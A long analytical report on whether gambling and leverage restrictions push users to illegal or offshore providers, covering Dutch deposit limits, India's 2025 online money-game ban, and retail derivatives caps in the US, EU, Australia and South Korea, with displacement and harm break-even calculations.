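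A change in method is a more likely explanation than a change in behaviour. The October figure for 2025 is more than four percentage points above the spring estimates for the two halves of that year, which average about 54.5%. In a letter to parliament on 29 October, the government also said that the general picture had not changed since the previous monitor (letter reproduced in 1848.nl's *Monitoringsrapportage online kansspelen najaar 2026 en Deelname aan kansspelen in Caribisch Nederland*, 2026).

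The 2024 figure is still the best available baseline, because nine months of that year came before the limits. If it is roughly right, illegal sites already took close to half of the money when most heavy players could still deposit as much as they liked with a licensed operator. VNLOK's point that about half of the money is outside the licensed market is therefore not evidence that the limits drove it there.

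### Separating the limits from the taxes

The government raised the gambling tax from 30.5% to 34.2% of operators' revenue in January 2025 and to 37.8% in January 2026. Operators can pass the tax on to players by paying out smaller prizes, which makes illegal sites more attractive. In July 2024, the government also banned online gambling companies from sponsoring television programmes and events, and a year later it banned them from sponsoring sport.

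The timing of the fall in licensed revenue makes it fairly easy to distinguish the effect of the limits from that of the tax rises. Ministerie van Financiën and Ksa's *Monitor effecten verhoging kansspelbelasting* (2026), a joint study by the finance ministry and the regulator, shows that online revenue dropped sharply in October 2024, three months before the first tax rise. Revenue then stayed fairly stable and rose slightly in the first quarter of 2026, just after the second tax rise. A deposit limit also explains the collapse in losses above €1,000 per account much better than a tax does. Operators could have reacted to the tax before it began, but they had little reason to do so by turning away their most profitable customers.

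The joint study also allows a better estimate of the fall than comparing September with May. It estimates that tax receipts for 2024 would have been €73 million lower if the player-protection rules had applied from January. At a tax rate of 30.5%, that corresponds to about €240 million less in player losses over nine months, or €27 million a month, which is about a fifth of licensed revenue. This is an upper estimate of the limits' effect, because it attributes the whole drop after October 2024 to the new rules, apart from a correction for the European football championship.

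The illegal market shows no comparable break. The study found that channelisation was already falling before the first tax rise, and it could not attribute the decline to any one measure. The corrected search data show steady growth in illegal revenue, in line with earlier years. Michel Groothuizen, the Ksa's chairman, says that illegal markets are growing in other European countries too, and names AI and cryptocurrency gambling among the causes. Britain is a partial counterexample, because the use of illegal sites there has shown no sustained growth.

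Illegal losses were €79 million a month in the first half of 2025, according to the spring 2026 estimate. If the limits caused all of the 23% rise in searches, and illegal losses rose by the same percentage, those losses would have been about €64 million a month without the limits. The extra €15 million is 55% of the €27 million that left licensed sites. At this rough displacement share, the limits would raise total harm if a euro lost on an illegal site did more than 1.8 times as much harm as a euro lost on a licensed one.

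That share is probably too high, because the illegal market was growing anyway and the three suspect operators may have inflated the number of searches. It could also be too low, if the people who moved lose far more per search than the average visitor. By contrast, the October series shows illegal losses falling by a third between 2024 and 2025.

The Ksa's two estimates of losses on illegal sites in 2025, published half a year apart, differ by about €14 million a month. If illegal sites are twice as harmful per euro, the limits do more harm than good once about €13 million a month moves to them. The difference between the estimates is therefore large enough to change the conclusion about whether the limits do more harm than good.

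Direct measures of harm are also inconclusive. Clinics treated 2,708 people for gambling problems in 2024, 10% more than in 2023, and the number rose again in 2025. But people often seek treatment years after their problems begin. In population surveys, 9% of online players were at high risk in both 2024 and spring 2025, but by then the new rules had been in force for only half a year.

### Keeping the limits and closing the gaps

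Groothuizen accepts part of the operators' argument. In SBC News' *Dutch regulator warns black market nearing half of gambling spend*, he says the affordability check may well lead people to open another licensed account or switch entirely to illegal sites, but he considers it inappropriate to ease player protection. VNLOK's members have a commercial interest in the question, since accounts with losses above €1,000 a month used to bring in three-quarters of their revenue.

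The alternative to easing the limits is to make illegal sites harder to use. In September 2026 the Ksa imposed an order on the illegal site LuckyGem, backed by penalties of up to €974,000 (Noeken, 2026, *Ksa legt last onder dwangsom op aan LuckyGem*). Groothuizen does not expect such orders to be enough. That month he called it "naïve" to think a national regulator could beat a cross-border market (Tupikova, 2026, *KSA Chairman*). He wants European action against illegal operators and the international infrastructure they use (Driessen, 2026, *Groothuizen pleit na commissiedebat voor Europese aanpak illegaal gokken*).

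In the letter of June 2026, the Staatssecretaris van Justitie en Veiligheid proposed a single deposit limit across all licensed operators, which the Ksa would record in a central register. A player who wanted a higher limit would have to pass three checks. The first two would end the application if the player's finances were under a guardian or administrator, or if the player had registered payment arrears. The third would compare the player's monthly income with necessary expenses, and might take some savings into account.

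A single limit would stop players using second accounts to get round the rules, but some of the money they deposit in those accounts would probably move to illegal sites. The state secretary has not yet decided how high the limit will be, and acknowledges that more players may leave if more have to take the affordability test.

The same concern led the state secretary to shelve the government's plan to raise the minimum age for the riskiest games from 18 to 21, which 85% of the public supported. In a survey, 15% of online players under 21 said they would look for ways to keep gambling, and 19% did not know what they would do. The state secretary added the two groups together and concluded that more than a third of young players might end up gambling illegally. This is a worst case because it assumes that everyone who was undecided would move to illegal sites. If those who moved gambled as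 much as the rest, the higher age limit would reduce harm unless illegal sites were more than 6.7 times as harmful as legal ones, assuming 15% moved, or more than about 3 times as harmful, assuming 34% did. The government will reconsider the age limit once it has made illegal sites hard enough to reach.

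## India's ban on real-money online games in 2025

In August 2025 the Indian parliament banned every online game played for money. Unlike the Dutch deposit limits, the ban left heavy players no legal place to gamble. Within about ten days most of the large domestic platforms had stopped offering real-money games, but offshore betting sites, which already had many Indian customers, stayed open.

### The Act and the early shutdown

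*The Promotion and Regulation of Online Gaming Act, 2025* (India Code, 2025) defines an online money game as one in which the player pays a fee, deposit or other stake in the hope of winning money or something of value, regardless of whether the game depends on skill or chance. This was a large change, because Indian courts had long distinguished games of skill from games of chance, and fantasy sports had legal protection as games of skill.

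The Act prohibits companies from offering such games, advertising them or processing payments for them. Offering such a game or processing its payments carries up to three years in prison and a fine of up to 10 million rupees. The Act sets no penalty for playing. It also covers services run from abroad, and lets the government block services that break the rules. E-sports tournaments with entry fees and prizes remain legal, as do social games without stakes.

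Parliament passed the Act on 21 August 2025, but the government brought it into force only on 1 May 2026. In December 2025, Head Digital Works, which runs the gaming platform A23, told the Supreme Court that the sector faced an unprecedented shutdown even though the law had not yet taken effect (Fazal, 2025, *SC flags need for three judge bench, pushes Online Gaming Law challenge*).

Head Digital Works is the lead petitioner in the constitutional challenge to the Act. According to Supreme Court Observer's *Challenge to the Promotion and Regulation of Online Gaming Act, 2025*, the main arguments are that a blanket ban is arbitrary, that it violates the right to carry on a trade, and that betting and gambling are matters for the states. In August 2026 the court agreed to hold a final hearing, and it does not appear to have ruled since.

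In a related case in May 2026, the Supreme Court upheld bans by the states of Tamil Nadu and Karnataka, and it has since dismissed the companies' review petitions (Tupikova (2026), in *Supreme Court of India Dismisses Junglee Games Review Petitions*). The judges held that betting on games of skill is not a protected trade. They also reasoned that a threat to "public order" can include social or economic disturbances, even without riots or violence, according to Shrivastava (2026), in *Why Supreme Court Held State Laws Banning Online Gaming Are Traceable To*.

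### What former players did

The main evidence on displacement comes from *Behavioural Reallocation after the Online Gaming Ban* (Banerjee and Banerjee, 2026), a study by CUTS International, an Indian research and consumer advocacy group. CUTS surveyed 3,000 adults who had played online for money before September 2025, 1,000 in each of three regions. It asked about their use of offshore sites before and after 1 September, the date by which most major platforms had disabled money play.

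| | Delhi region | Tamil Nadu | Maharashtra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month of survey | Nov 2025 | Dec 2025 | Jan 2026 |
| Used offshore sites before | 68.3% | 67.8% | 66.7% |
| Used offshore sites after | 82.0% | 83.0% | 91.7% |
| Offshore users who played daily, after | 42.3% | 45% | 43% |

Across the whole sample, offshore use rose from 67.6% to 85.6%. The legal platforms were closed, so the remaining 14.4% (433 people) had apparently stopped playing online for money.

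Offshore users also played more often and for longer after the ban. Before it, 2% to 3.4% of them played daily and 1% to 3.4% had sessions of more than two hours. Afterwards, both shares were above 40%. Banerjee and Banerjee give no comparable figures for the time these people had spent on domestic platforms, so the increase does not show that they gambled more overall. Someone who had played daily on an Indian site and weekly offshore, and then moved all their play offshore, would count as a new daily offshore player without having added any sessions.

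*Access to Offshore Betting Websites after the Online Gaming Ban* (Banerjee and Banerjee, 2025), an earlier report covering only the Delhi region, found that 247 of the 317 respondents who had never used offshore sites (78%) started using them after the ban, while 110 of the 683 who had used them (16%) stopped. The report gives these shares as 24.7% and 11% because it divides by the whole sample. More people started than stopped, and the difference is statistically significant, but a significance test can't correct for how CUTS chose its respondents.

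Banerjee and Banerjee suggest that the increase was larger in Maharashtra because respondents there were older, richer and more often self-employed, so they could better afford to continue. Another possible explanation is that they were the last to answer the survey, so they had two months longer than respondents in Delhi to find an offshore site.

In 30 follow-up interviews, players said they moved to offshore sites because it was convenient. The sites had the same games, players already knew the big brands, and friends or groups on Telegram and WhatsApp shared the links. In Norway in 2007, by contrast, few people gambled on foreign websites. But CUTS interviewed only people who kept playing on offshore sites, so the interviews can't show why others stopped.

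### How much of the money moved

The headline figures count anyone who used an offshore site, however little they bet. The surveys also asked people which bracket their monthly spending fell in, for domestic platforms before the ban and for offshore sites before and after it. Banerjee and Banerjee do not add up these answers. The table below does, using the midpoint of each bracket and 25,000 rupees for the top one, which has no upper limit.

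| Average monthly spending per respondent, in rupees | Delhi region | Tamil Nadu |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic platforms, before | 5,040 | 8,160 |
| Offshore sites, before | 1,560 | 2,080 |
| Total before | 6,600 | 10,240 |
| Offshore sites, after (total) | 5,150 | 7,380 |
| Change in total | −22% | −28% |

On these figures, former players' total spending fell by roughly a quarter. Offshore spending in the Delhi region rose by 3,590 rupees per person, or 71% of the 5,040 rupees that the closure blocked. This displacement share was 65% in Tamil Nadu. The simple break-even rule applies because the domestic platforms had disabled money play for everyone, so nobody could circumvent the closure. The ban raised total harm among these players if a rupee spent offshore did more than about 1.4 times (Delhi) or 1.5 times (Tamil Nadu) as much harm as a rupee spent on an Indian platform.

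The result depends on some uncertain assumptions. If people in the top bracket spent 50,000 rupees on average, the fall in Delhi shrinks to 15% and the displacement share rises to 81%, while the Tamil Nadu figures barely change. Double counting is a bigger worry, because the total for before the ban is too high if respondents included offshore play in their reported spending on domestic platforms. In the extreme case where they included all of it, total spending rose by 2% in Delhi and fell by 10% in Tamil Nadu.

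The calculation can't be done with any confidence for Maharashtra, because the report gives conflicting figures for spending before the ban. About 1% of offshore users there spent 10,000 rupees or more a month according to the text, but 20% did according to the table by income and 26% according to the table by age. Depending on which figure is right, total spending fell by between 30% and 48%, and the displacement share was between 23% and 65%.

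There are other signs of careless data handling. The same test statistic, 384.03, appears for three different tables, one on income in Delhi and two on age in Maharashtra. In the Delhi report, exactly 23 people played daily before the ban, 23 had sessions of over two hours and 23 played more than five sessions a day. After the ban, the lowest category of each of those three questions contains exactly 30 people. Among Delhi respondents aged 25 to 34, the top three brackets of domestic spending contained 123, 22 and 20 people, and so did the same brackets of offshore spending after the ban. Perhaps these players moved their whole budgets across unchanged, but it would be unusual for 165 people's gambling to be so stable, and they may just have given the same answer twice.

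Some of the reported playing times are hard to believe. After the ban, 44% of Delhi's offshore users reported sessions of more than two hours and 38% reported more than five sessions a day. Anyone in both groups would be gambling for more than ten hours a day, yet three-quarters of the sample had salaried jobs.

### Who the surveys left out

CUTS recruited people it judged suitable, asked them to refer others, and used a database of players from its earlier research, so its sample was not random. In the Delhi report, Banerjee and Banerjee describe the target group as former players "who may have continued such activity on offshore or unregulated platforms". If the recruiters looked for people who had continued, they would find few who had stopped. Referrals add to the problem, since a player who belongs to a Telegram betting group will tend to refer other members of it. More than 90% of respondents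 were men, and about three-quarters came from households earning at least 100,000 rupees a month.

Two-thirds of the sample already used offshore sites before the ban. This has little effect on the share who stopped playing, because 84% of earlier offshore users in Delhi continued and 78% of the others started. If only a tenth of the sample had been earlier users and both groups had behaved the same way, 21% would have stopped instead of 18%. But offshore use would have risen from 10% to 79%, instead of from 68% to 82%. The size of the increase therefore depends largely on who was in the sample, so a small increase would not have been reassuring.

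Reweighting can't correct for how the other third were recruited. Light players who gave up when their app stopped taking money had little reason to be in a betting group or to answer a survey about one. Most of the former slot machine players in SINTEF's Norwegian survey were light players of this kind. If India had many such players, the true share who stopped is well above 14%. Missing them would affect estimates of spending less, because light players spend little.

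The surveys of former players also leave out people who had not yet started gambling. A ban can reduce gambling by keeping such people from starting, and the domestic platforms had recruited players through heavy advertising, with endorsements from celebrities and influencers. Other people may have started gambling offshore after September 2025. Because the surveys miss both groups, they can't show whether total gambling in India rose or fell.

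Banerjee and Banerjee acknowledge that the answers depend on respondents' memory and candour, and warn that their sample does not represent the country.

They also thank MSL, a communications consultancy, for supporting the project, without naming a client. The reports mainly recommend replacing the ban with a regulated domestic market, which is what the closed platforms would want. This is a reason to give more weight to the tables than to the summary, though it doesn't make the answers false. The summary describes "reallocation" instead of "cessation" and leaves out the fall in total spending that the tables imply.

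Payment records would be a better test of the total if someone could identify the relevant payments. Players told CUTS that they paid offshore sites through bank transfers and UPI, India's instant payment system, sometimes using intermediaries' accounts or newly generated QR codes. Such a payment may look to a bank like a transfer to a private person.

### Blocking the offshore sites

By January 2026 the government had blocked more than 7,800 links to betting and gambling sites, including 242 in the latest round. That count is a poor measure of how much gambling the blocks prevented, because an operator can copy its site to a new address and send customers the link through a messaging group.

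The surveys suggest that the blocks had little effect on people already determined to play. In the Delhi region, 94% of respondents who rated deposits and withdrawals on offshore sites found them easy or very easy. In Maharashtra, where CUTS ran its survey in the same month as the latest round of blocks, nine in ten respondents were using offshore sites. But the surveys had no comparison group of players without blocks, and blocking may work better on casual players, whom the sample probably lacks.

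The surveys also can't show how well the Act works against offshore sites, because all three ended before it took effect in May 2026. Banerjee and Banerjee give its start date as 1 October 2025, which is seven months too early. The blocks up to January 2026 must have relied on older law, and the Act's ban on processing payments did not yet apply. CUTS measured what happens when the legal platforms close but the government has not yet used its main new powers against the illegal ones. If banks can recognise payments to illegal sites, displacement since May 2026 may be lower.

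Some gambling may have moved into the categories that the Act still allows. At the Supreme Court hearing in August 2026, a lawyer for the Centre for Accountability and Systemic Change, a campaign group, said it had given the government a list of 2,000 apps that still offered betting despite the law (SahilOnline's *SC to hear pleas challenging new online gaming law* (2026)). The group wants the court to order action against platforms that present gambling as social games or e-sports. Its list is an allegation by a party to the case, and the number of apps doesn't show how many people use them.

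Illegal betting was a large business well before the ban. India's financial-crime agency, the Enforcement Directorate, estimates that a single network, Mahadev, and its allied platforms generated about 430 billion rupees in criminal proceeds over seven years, or about 61 billion a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Mahadev case probe* (2026). By comparison, a background paper from PIB, the government's press office, projected that the entire online gaming sector would reach 316 billion rupees by 2027. Most of Mahadev's seven years came before the domestic platforms closed, so the ban can't account for the network's size. The prior existence of such a large illegal network helps explain why players so easily found somewhere else to play.

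### The case for the ban

In the Act's preamble, parliament blames online money games for serious financial, psychological and public health harms, especially among young and poor people. It accuses the industry of using addictive algorithms, manipulative design and bots that pose as players, and links the games to fraud, money laundering and, in some cases, terrorist financing. It also acknowledges that many services operate from abroad and are hard to police.

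The ban's supporters give no figures for these claims, but the claims matter for estimating the harm ratio. CUTS calls the closed platforms "regulated", which suggests a gap in safety like the one between a licensed Dutch casino and an illegal one. According to the preamble, however, the sector had no dedicated legal framework. Banerjee and Banerjee themselves describe the old system's oversight and complaint procedures as "at least theoretically available", and they recommend making the industry's voluntary codes of conduct binding. If the domestic platforms protected players only as far as they chose to, the harm ratio may have been close to 1. In that case, the ban would still reduce harm at a displacement share of 70%.

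A player cheated by an offshore site, however, has almost no way to recover the money, and parents or police are less likely to find out what is happening. CUTS heard about a day labourer whose child lost about 120,000 rupees on offshore games, much of it from a loan meant for repairs to the family's home. It is unclear from the account whether the losses came before or after the ban, and the child could have lost the same money on an Indian app with weak age checks. With a break-even ratio as low as 1.4 or 1.5, even a modest difference in safety between offshore and Indian platforms would determine whether the ban helped or hurt existing players, but the surveys did not measure that difference.

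## Limits on retail derivatives in the United States, Europe, Australia and South Korea

Regulators of retail derivatives have rarely gone as far as India did with online games. Most let people keep trading but limit the leverage brokers may offer. A trader who dislikes the limit can stop trading, trade smaller amounts, qualify for an exemption, or open an account with a broker in another country.

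### How leverage magnifies losses

Suppose a trader puts up $1,000 to bet that the euro will rise against the dollar, and the euro falls by 1% instead. The result depends on the leverage:

| Leverage | Size of position | Loss from a 1% fall | Fall that wipes out the $1,000 | Cost of the trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5:1 | $5,000 | $50 | 20% | $1.50 |
| 50:1 | $50,000 | $500 | 2% | $15 |
| 400:1 | $400,000 | $4,000 | 0.25% | $120 |

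At 400:1 leverage, the 1% fall costs four times the trader's deposit. If the broker doesn't close the position in time, the trader may owe the broker another $3,000.

The last column assumes a spread of 0.03%. The spread is the gap between a broker's buying and selling prices, and most retail currency brokers earn their money from it. It is charged on the whole position, so a trader at 50:1 pays 1.5% of the $1,000 on each trade. Six trades in a day cost 9% of the $1,000, even if the exchange rate ends where it began.

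People want leverage because it multiplies gains as well as losses. But the trader pays the spread on every trade, so heavy use of leverage tends to drain an account even when the trader guesses right half the time. The broker earns more from larger positions, so it has a reason to offer plenty of leverage.

### The US cap on currency trading

In October 2010 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives in the United States, capped leverage in retail currency trading at 50:1 for major currency pairs and 20:1 for others. European regulators set no cap at the time, and brokers there almost always offered more than 50:1. *Should Retail Investors' Leverage Be Limited?* (Heimer and Simsek, 2017) used European traders as a control group to estimate the cap's effects.

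The data came from a social network for currency traders, which copied its members' trading records directly from nearly 50 brokers. The main sample has 1,193 US and 1,479 European traders and runs from May 2010 to April 2011. The two groups were similar in age, experience and trading style, and their trading volumes rose and fell together before the cap.

After the cap, the average US trader's volume fell by 23% relative to that of European traders, or by 18% in an alternative estimate that allows for monthly changes at each broker. The number of trades fell by only about 10%, so much of the reduction came from smaller positions. The effect was strongest in the first months and became fairly small after February 2011.

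Heimer and Simsek also sorted traders into five groups each month by how much leverage they had used the month before. The US group with the highest leverage lost an average of 44% of its money per month before the cap and about 20% afterwards. The low-leverage group lost 3% before and 2% after. Some of the improvement also occurred in Europe. After subtracting it, the gap between the high- and low-leverage groups had narrowed by 18 percentage points, a reduction in losses of about 40% relative to the original 44%.

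The 40% is a loss rate averaged over traders, counting small and large accounts equally, so it does not show how many dollars the cap saved. The groups could also contain different people each month, so the average would have improved if the most reckless traders had left, even if everyone else traded as before. A separate test, which compares each trader's trades with their own earlier ones, largely rules this out as the whole explanation. In that test, losses per trade fell by about 20 percentage points as a share of the money put up.

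Traders probably did better mainly because they paid less in spreads. If the average spread was 0.02%, spreads made up about 60% of the high-leverage group's losses before the cap. If it was 0.03% to 0.04%, spreads explain the whole difference between the high- and low-leverage groups.

Announcing a leverage cap had much less effect than the cap itself. When the CFTC said in January 2010 that it wanted to limit leverage to 10:1, Google searches for "forex leverage" jumped, but neither trading volume nor returns changed significantly.

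### What the US data could not show

The social network could record a move abroad only if the new broker worked with the network and the trader linked the new account. Otherwise, a trader who left for an offshore broker would look the same in its data as one who quit, and a trader who kept a US account for small positions and opened a foreign one for large positions would look like one who had cut back.

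The 23% therefore measures the fall in trading on the accounts in the data. The displacement share could in principle be anything from zero to one. A trader who moved abroad to keep 200:1 leverage would have gained nothing from the cap.

Some evidence suggests that few did. Heimer and Simsek treated each trader's last recorded trade as a sign of leaving and found no increase in departures among US traders after the cap. They estimate that departures fell by 8.5%, but the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from no change. The number of new US traders fell by about 10%, and some people who would have joined may have signed up directly with foreign brokers instead. Heimer and Simsek advise caution about these estimates because a last trade on a social network is only a rough sign that someone has closed an account.

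Moving was also hard because brokers checked passports, linked each account to a bank account in the client's own country, and applied that country's rules. Most traders had little reason to try, since before the cap only 15% to 20% of trades, on average, used leverage above 50:1. Stricter caps, such as those Europe later adopted, give more people a reason to look elsewhere.

At first, some US traders could avoid the cap without switching brokers, because at least one large broker ignored it for several months. That broker later paid heavy fines.

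The cap seems to have hurt currency brokers. The capital they held above the legal minimum fell by about 25% relative to other brokers. Roughly 25 retail currency brokers were registered with the CFTC in 2010, and only four remained by the time of the study. Heimer and Simsek suspect that lost revenue caused many of the closures, but they did not test this.

### The European caps of 2018

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national financial regulators, went further in 2018. In July it banned the sale to retail clients of binary options, which pay a fixed sum if a price meets some condition, such as being above a certain level at noon, and otherwise pay nothing. In August it capped leverage on CFDs at 30:1 for major currency pairs, 20:1 for other currency pairs, gold and major share indices, 10:1 for other commodities and smaller indices, 5:1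 for individual shares and 2:1 for cryptocurrencies.

Brokers also had to close a client's positions once the account fell to half of the required deposit, and could no longer let clients lose more than they had paid in. This negative balance protection would cancel the $3,000 debt in the example above. ESMA also restricted bonuses for trading and made brokers publish the percentage of their clients who lost money.

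ESMA's powers were temporary, so the measures expired in July 2019. By then nearly all national regulators had adopted permanent versions.

ESMA (2020) told the European Commission that national regulators had seen fewer retail CFD accounts, less trading and less client money under the limits than in the same period a year earlier. Clients paid much less in costs, and brokers forcibly closed fewer positions. The share of accounts that made a profit barely changed. This fits the US evidence that the cap there reduced the size of losses mainly by lowering trading costs.

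The report gives the direction of these changes but not their size, and it has no control group. It also relies on licensed brokers' records, which overstate the fall.

To find out where clients went, ESMA invited comments and received ten responses. Eight came from firms or industry associations, one from a retail trader who wanted binary options back, and one from ESMA's stakeholder advisory group. Several respondents reported that retail clients were trading more with unregulated or non-EU brokers. Firms that had lost revenue had a reason to emphasise this, but they were also well placed to know, since departing clients may tell a broker where they are going. ESMA does not report how many clients left or how much they traded afterwards, so nobody can calculate a displacement share from its report.

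Some clients stayed in the EU but switched products. Respondents named turbo certificates, securities that magnify the movement of a price and expire early if the price reaches a set level. These clients may still use a regulated firm, but the caps on CFDs do not apply to the new products.

The ban on binary options eliminated the licensed retail market almost completely. How many former customers continued with unlicensed sites is unknown.

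### Becoming a professional client

The European limits protect only retail clients. A client can ask the broker to reclassify them as a professional, and the leverage cap and negative balance protection then no longer apply. National regulators told ESMA that the number of clients reclassified this way had increased after the measures.

EU law has three numerical tests for this status, based on how often the client trades, the size of their investments, and their work experience in finance. The client must normally meet two of them. In July 2019, ESMA reminded brokers that passing two tests is only an indication. The broker must also assess whether the client can make investment decisions and understand the risks, and must warn the client about the protections they will lose.

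Brokers have a financial interest in approving these requests, and some advertised professional status to their retail clients. ESMA listed "Enjoy higher leverage as a Pro" among the slogans it considers unacceptable. It also objects to a plain comparison of the leverage available to retail and professional clients, because that too encourages people to apply.

Reclassification is a lawful form of circumvention, in the sense used for adult websites and gambling. The client keeps using the same broker without the limit. This trading may do more harm than it did before the cap (k greater than 1), because the client also gives up other protections that come with retail status. The broker no longer counts the account as retail, so recorded retail trading and losses fall even if the client trades as before.

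An exemption of this kind makes sense if it selects people who can handle the risk, which is also the idea behind verified access to AI capabilities. When industry associations asked ESMA for a new category of experienced retail clients, it replied that it had no evidence that any subset of retail clients lost less money or lost less often. Results did not differ systematically with the number of trades a client had made.

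Poland introduced such a category anyway. Clients living in Poland who meet several conditions on knowledge and experience qualify as experienced and can trade currencies, major share indices and gold with a deposit of 1% of the position (100:1 leverage). ESMA's summary of the Polish rules mentions no other exemption for these clients, so they apparently keep negative balance protection.

Whether this reduces harm depends on what the clients would otherwise do. Suppose a trader limited to 30:1 suffers harm of 1, a trader at 100:1 with a Polish broker suffers 2, and a trader with an offshore broker suffers 4. If a fraction m of experienced traders would go offshore without the special category, their average harm without it is 1 + 3m. If the category keeps them all with Polish brokers and they all use the higher leverage, their average harm is 2. The category therefore helps only if more than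 a third of them would have left, because those who would have stayed anyway now take more risk. The numbers are made up, but they show why a regulator needs an estimate of displacement before it relaxes a rule for this reason.

### Brokers that sent clients to their own affiliates

Many CFD brokers belong to international groups with one company in the EU and others elsewhere. ESMA observed that some of the EU companies were telling retail clients in advertisements that they could move their accounts to a sister company outside the EU, where the caps did not apply.

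Some firms compared, on their EU websites, the leverage available from each company in their group. Others automatically redirected people to the foreign company's site when they typed in the EU address or found the EU company through a search engine. Foreign companies also used location-based advertising to show people in the EU offers of higher leverage. On websites shared by a whole group, the default could be an account with a foreign company.

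This makes displacement much easier than in the gambling cases. The owner of a Norwegian slot machine had no foreign casino to recommend, whereas a CFD broker had a reason to help its clients move because its group kept them. The clients could also stay with the same brand. A client who moved would count as lost in the EU company's accounts but not in the group's worldwide accounts.

A non-EU broker without EU authorisation may serve an EU client only if the client takes the initiative. In ESMA's view, advertising by a sister company counts as an approach to the client, so the exception does not apply. ESMA also considers that EU brokers who encourage clients to move to a non-EU company may be breaking the ban on circumventing the caps. As good practice, it suggests a message on group websites directing EU visitors to the EU company's site.

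Traders who seek out a foreign broker without being solicited are still free to use one. Enforcement can therefore reduce how many traders move to foreign brokers because of advertising, but it does little to stop the most determined traders.

*Risky business* (2026), a review of 52 CFD issuers by the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), later found some of the same practices. Some firms used their Australian regulation as a selling point on the websites of offshore affiliates, and some of these sites wrongly suggested that the offshore company's products were subject to Australian regulation. A client could then move to an offshore account without realising that it had less protection. After ASIC intervened, firms corrected such statements and blocked people in Australia from affiliates' websites.

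### Losses at licensed brokers in Australia

Australia adopted similar leverage caps on 29 March 2021, ranging from 30:1 to 2:1, together with negative balance protection and limits on inducements. Before that, traders could take positions of up to 500 times their outlay, according to *ASIC proposes CFD product intervention order extension* (Dastoor, 2021).

ASIC (2022) collected data from CFD issuers for the 12 months before the order and the first six months after it. Average quarterly net losses across all retail accounts fell by 91%, from A$372 million to A$33 million. ASIC also reported 51% fewer loss-making accounts, 87% fewer forced closures of positions and 88% fewer cases of clients owing money to their broker. The number of active retail accounts fell by 29%, from 504,905 to 357,841 (Hobart, 2026, *ASIC Proposes 10-Year CFD Order Extension to 2037*).

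Losses fell much more than the number of accounts, so the departure of average clients cannot explain most of the change. The average quarterly loss per active account fell from A$737 before the order to A$92 afterwards. If the 147,000 accounts that disappeared had each lost the earlier average of A$737, together they would have lost only A$108 million of the original A$372 million.

If the owners of all these accounts had moved offshore and lost A$108 million a quarter there, the order would still have reduced total harm unless a dollar lost offshore did more than 3.1 times as much harm as a dollar lost with a licensed issuer. But heavy traders had more reason to leave, so the missing accounts may have produced a larger share of the original losses. If they had produced half, the threshold would fall to 1.8. The calculation also leaves out anyone who kept a small Australian account and opened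 a larger one abroad.

The order may not have caused all of the 91% fall in net losses. The comparison has no control group, and the year before the order included the volatile markets of 2020. Net losses also depend on how much the winning accounts make, so one good half-year can shrink them a lot. Loss-making accounts fell by 51% and active accounts by only 29%, so the share of accounts that lost money must have fallen by about three-tenths. In Europe, similar rules left that share almost unchanged. Fewer forced closures could have turned some losing accounts into winning ones, but favourable markets probably helped too.

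Later figures suggest a smaller but still large reduction. In the financial year 2023–24, ASIC counted 133,674 retail clients who lost money, with net losses of more than A$458 million, including A$73 million in fees. That is about A$115 million a quarter, more than three times the figure for the first six months but 69% below the level before the order. This comparison may overstate the rebound, because the A$458 million seems to count only clients who lost money, whereas the earlier figures subtract other clients' profits.

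Wholesale clients, the Australian equivalent of professional clients, lost even more. Seventy per cent of them lost money in 2023–24, A$738 million in total. The order does not protect them, and its headline results exclude them. ASIC found that reclassifications from retail to wholesale were heavily concentrated at five issuers, and it has begun to review how firms make these decisions. This concentration suggests that brokers' own policies matter a good deal, because clients' wishes alone would probably produce a more even spread.

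It is unclear how many of these wholesale clients had been retail clients before the order. If all of them had, their losses and those of the remaining retail clients at licensed issuers fell by about 20%, from A$372 million a quarter before the order to about A$299 million in 2023–24. The true fall was probably larger, since some wholesale clients must have had that status all along. The estimate ranges from 20% to 69% depending on how many clients were reclassified, which the retail figures alone don't show.

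None of these figures covers offshore brokers. The Australian CFD and FX Association (2022), an industry body with an interest in higher leverage limits, claimed that many experienced traders were asking for wholesale status or "heading to offshore trading venues". ASIC had asked individual investors whether they had replaced CFDs with other products or applied for wholesale status because of the order. One investor replied that he traded as often as before and had not switched to other products, but had applied for wholesale status. His trading could therefore leave the retail statistics without changing, though a single answer cannot show how common this was.

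Before extending the order in 2022, ASIC received 49 submissions, including 32 from CFD investors. ASIC's *Explanatory Statement* (2022) reports that most respondents opposed the leverage limits but supported the other protections. One issuer, however, analysed the question and concluded that higher leverage was not good for retail clients. The statement does not discuss clients moving offshore, and it bases its conclusion that the order works "efficiently and effectively" on data from licensed issuers.

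Licensed firms were not always safe either. ASIC found that some issuers gave clients "margin discounts" for holding opposite positions. A client who bet A$30,000 on a rise and A$30,000 on a fall in the same price would seem to have no exposure, so the issuer asked for a smaller deposit or none. The client still paid charges on both positions, and closing one could leave the other far larger than the leverage limit allowed. Twenty-eight issuers refunded more than A$36 million for this. In Britain, Investment Week's *FCA crackdown leads 24 CFD firms to cease operating since 2025* (2026) reports that 24 CFD firms have closed during a campaign against abuse of authorisation by the Financial Conduct Authority, the financial regulator. Misconduct at licensed firms lowers the harm ratio and so raises the break-even share.

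### South Korean traders in foreign markets

South Korea restricted small traders mainly by making contracts larger. In 2012 it multiplied the size of options on its main share index, the KOSPI 200, by five, so that one index point was worth 500,000 won instead of 100,000. In the same year it cut the maximum leverage in retail currency trading from 20:1 to 10:1.

The number of KOSPI 200 options traded fell 84%, from about 3.67 billion in 2011, when they were the most heavily traded derivative in the world, to 0.58 billion in 2013. Most of this drop was due to the new contracts being five times as large. Trading in 2013 was equivalent to about 2.9 billion of the old contracts, or 21% less than in 2011. These totals also include banks, investment funds and foreign traders, so they cannot show how many small Korean traders stopped.

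Korean individuals have since come to trade heavily in foreign markets. Many buy leveraged funds listed in the United States, which aim for two or three times the daily movement of an index or a share. Funds listed in Korea may offer at most twice the movement. Some also trade crypto derivatives on foreign exchanges, since Korean crypto exchanges do not offer them. The old restrictions at home can explain only part of this growth in foreign trading, because most of it came long after 2012, once phone apps had made foreign trading easy and US technology shares were rising.

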